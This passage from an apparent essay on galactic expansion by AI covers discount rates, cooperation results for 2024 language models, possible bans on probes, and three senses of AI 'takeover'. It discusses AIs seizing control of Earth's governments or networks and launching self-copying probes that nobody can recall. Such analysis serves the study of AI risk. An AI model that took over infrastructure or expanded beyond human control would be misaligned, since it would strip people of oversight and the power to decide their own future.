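
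Delay could make distant stars nearly worthless to an AI that wants results at home. If it values each year 1 percent less than the year before, the first message from a probe sent to the nearest star at 0.1c would arrive after 46 years and keep 63 percent of its value. At the same probe speed, a message from 1,000 light-years away would arrive after 11,000 years and be worth practically nothing. But an AI that cares equally about all times and places would not have this reason to avoid expanding.

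Vallstrom also expects evolution to favour AIs that cooperate, and thinks cooperative AIs would need a good reason to transform a galaxy. He cites the absence of visible expansion as support, but that is evidence about AIs' motives only if old AIs exist. Competition can also favour the least restrained AIs, since those that expand gain the new territory. In one experiment he cites on language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated, Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated weakly, and GPT-4o failed to cooperate. Results from these 2024 models are weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave, but they give no reason to expect all AIs to behave alike.

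According to Ivliev, the writer Sergey Popov argues that rational AI would abandon galactic expansion if people wanted it mainly for prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees about prestige but sees no reason for an AI to refuse backups that take few resources. He expects a careful AI to limit copying and keep the ability to shut down each colony.

People could also forbid expansion. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying widespread space settlement and restricting the capture of resources beyond Earth, to keep options open. A century's delay would put almost nothing out of reach. But a ban would be hard to enforce, because it would have to stop every person and AI able to launch a self-copying probe.

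A single AI that launched probes would be enough to start a wave of expansion. If 100 AIs could launch probes and each independently had a 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 63 percent. With 1,000 AIs, it would be more than 99.99 percent. AIs with similar training might make similar choices, which would lower these figures. Still, expansion is likely once it requires few resources, unless almost every AI has a firm reason not to expand or somebody can stop the others.

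### Three meanings of "take over"

An AI could take over Earth without sending anything into space. It would need control of governments, armies, factories or computer networks, and a radio signal can travel between any of these in a fraction of a second. The size of the galaxy is therefore no reason to worry less about this kind of takeover, and estimates of probe speeds don't help predict when it might happen.

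How soon anyone could control launches depends on how long preparation takes. That could be decades if industry grows quickly, or many centuries if it grows slowly or self-copying factories prove hard to build. Travel time matters mainly because slow probes would give people longer to recall or overtake them. People could hold this control and use it to forbid launches, or to send machines that obey them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* gives one reason not to leave such decisions to later generations. It estimates that about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

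Of the three, only presence across the galaxy has to wait for the probes to spread. Long travel times put a galaxy full of machines far in the future, but they don't make it improbable. If working probes leave and nobody can stop them, they will spend most of the wait flying and building.
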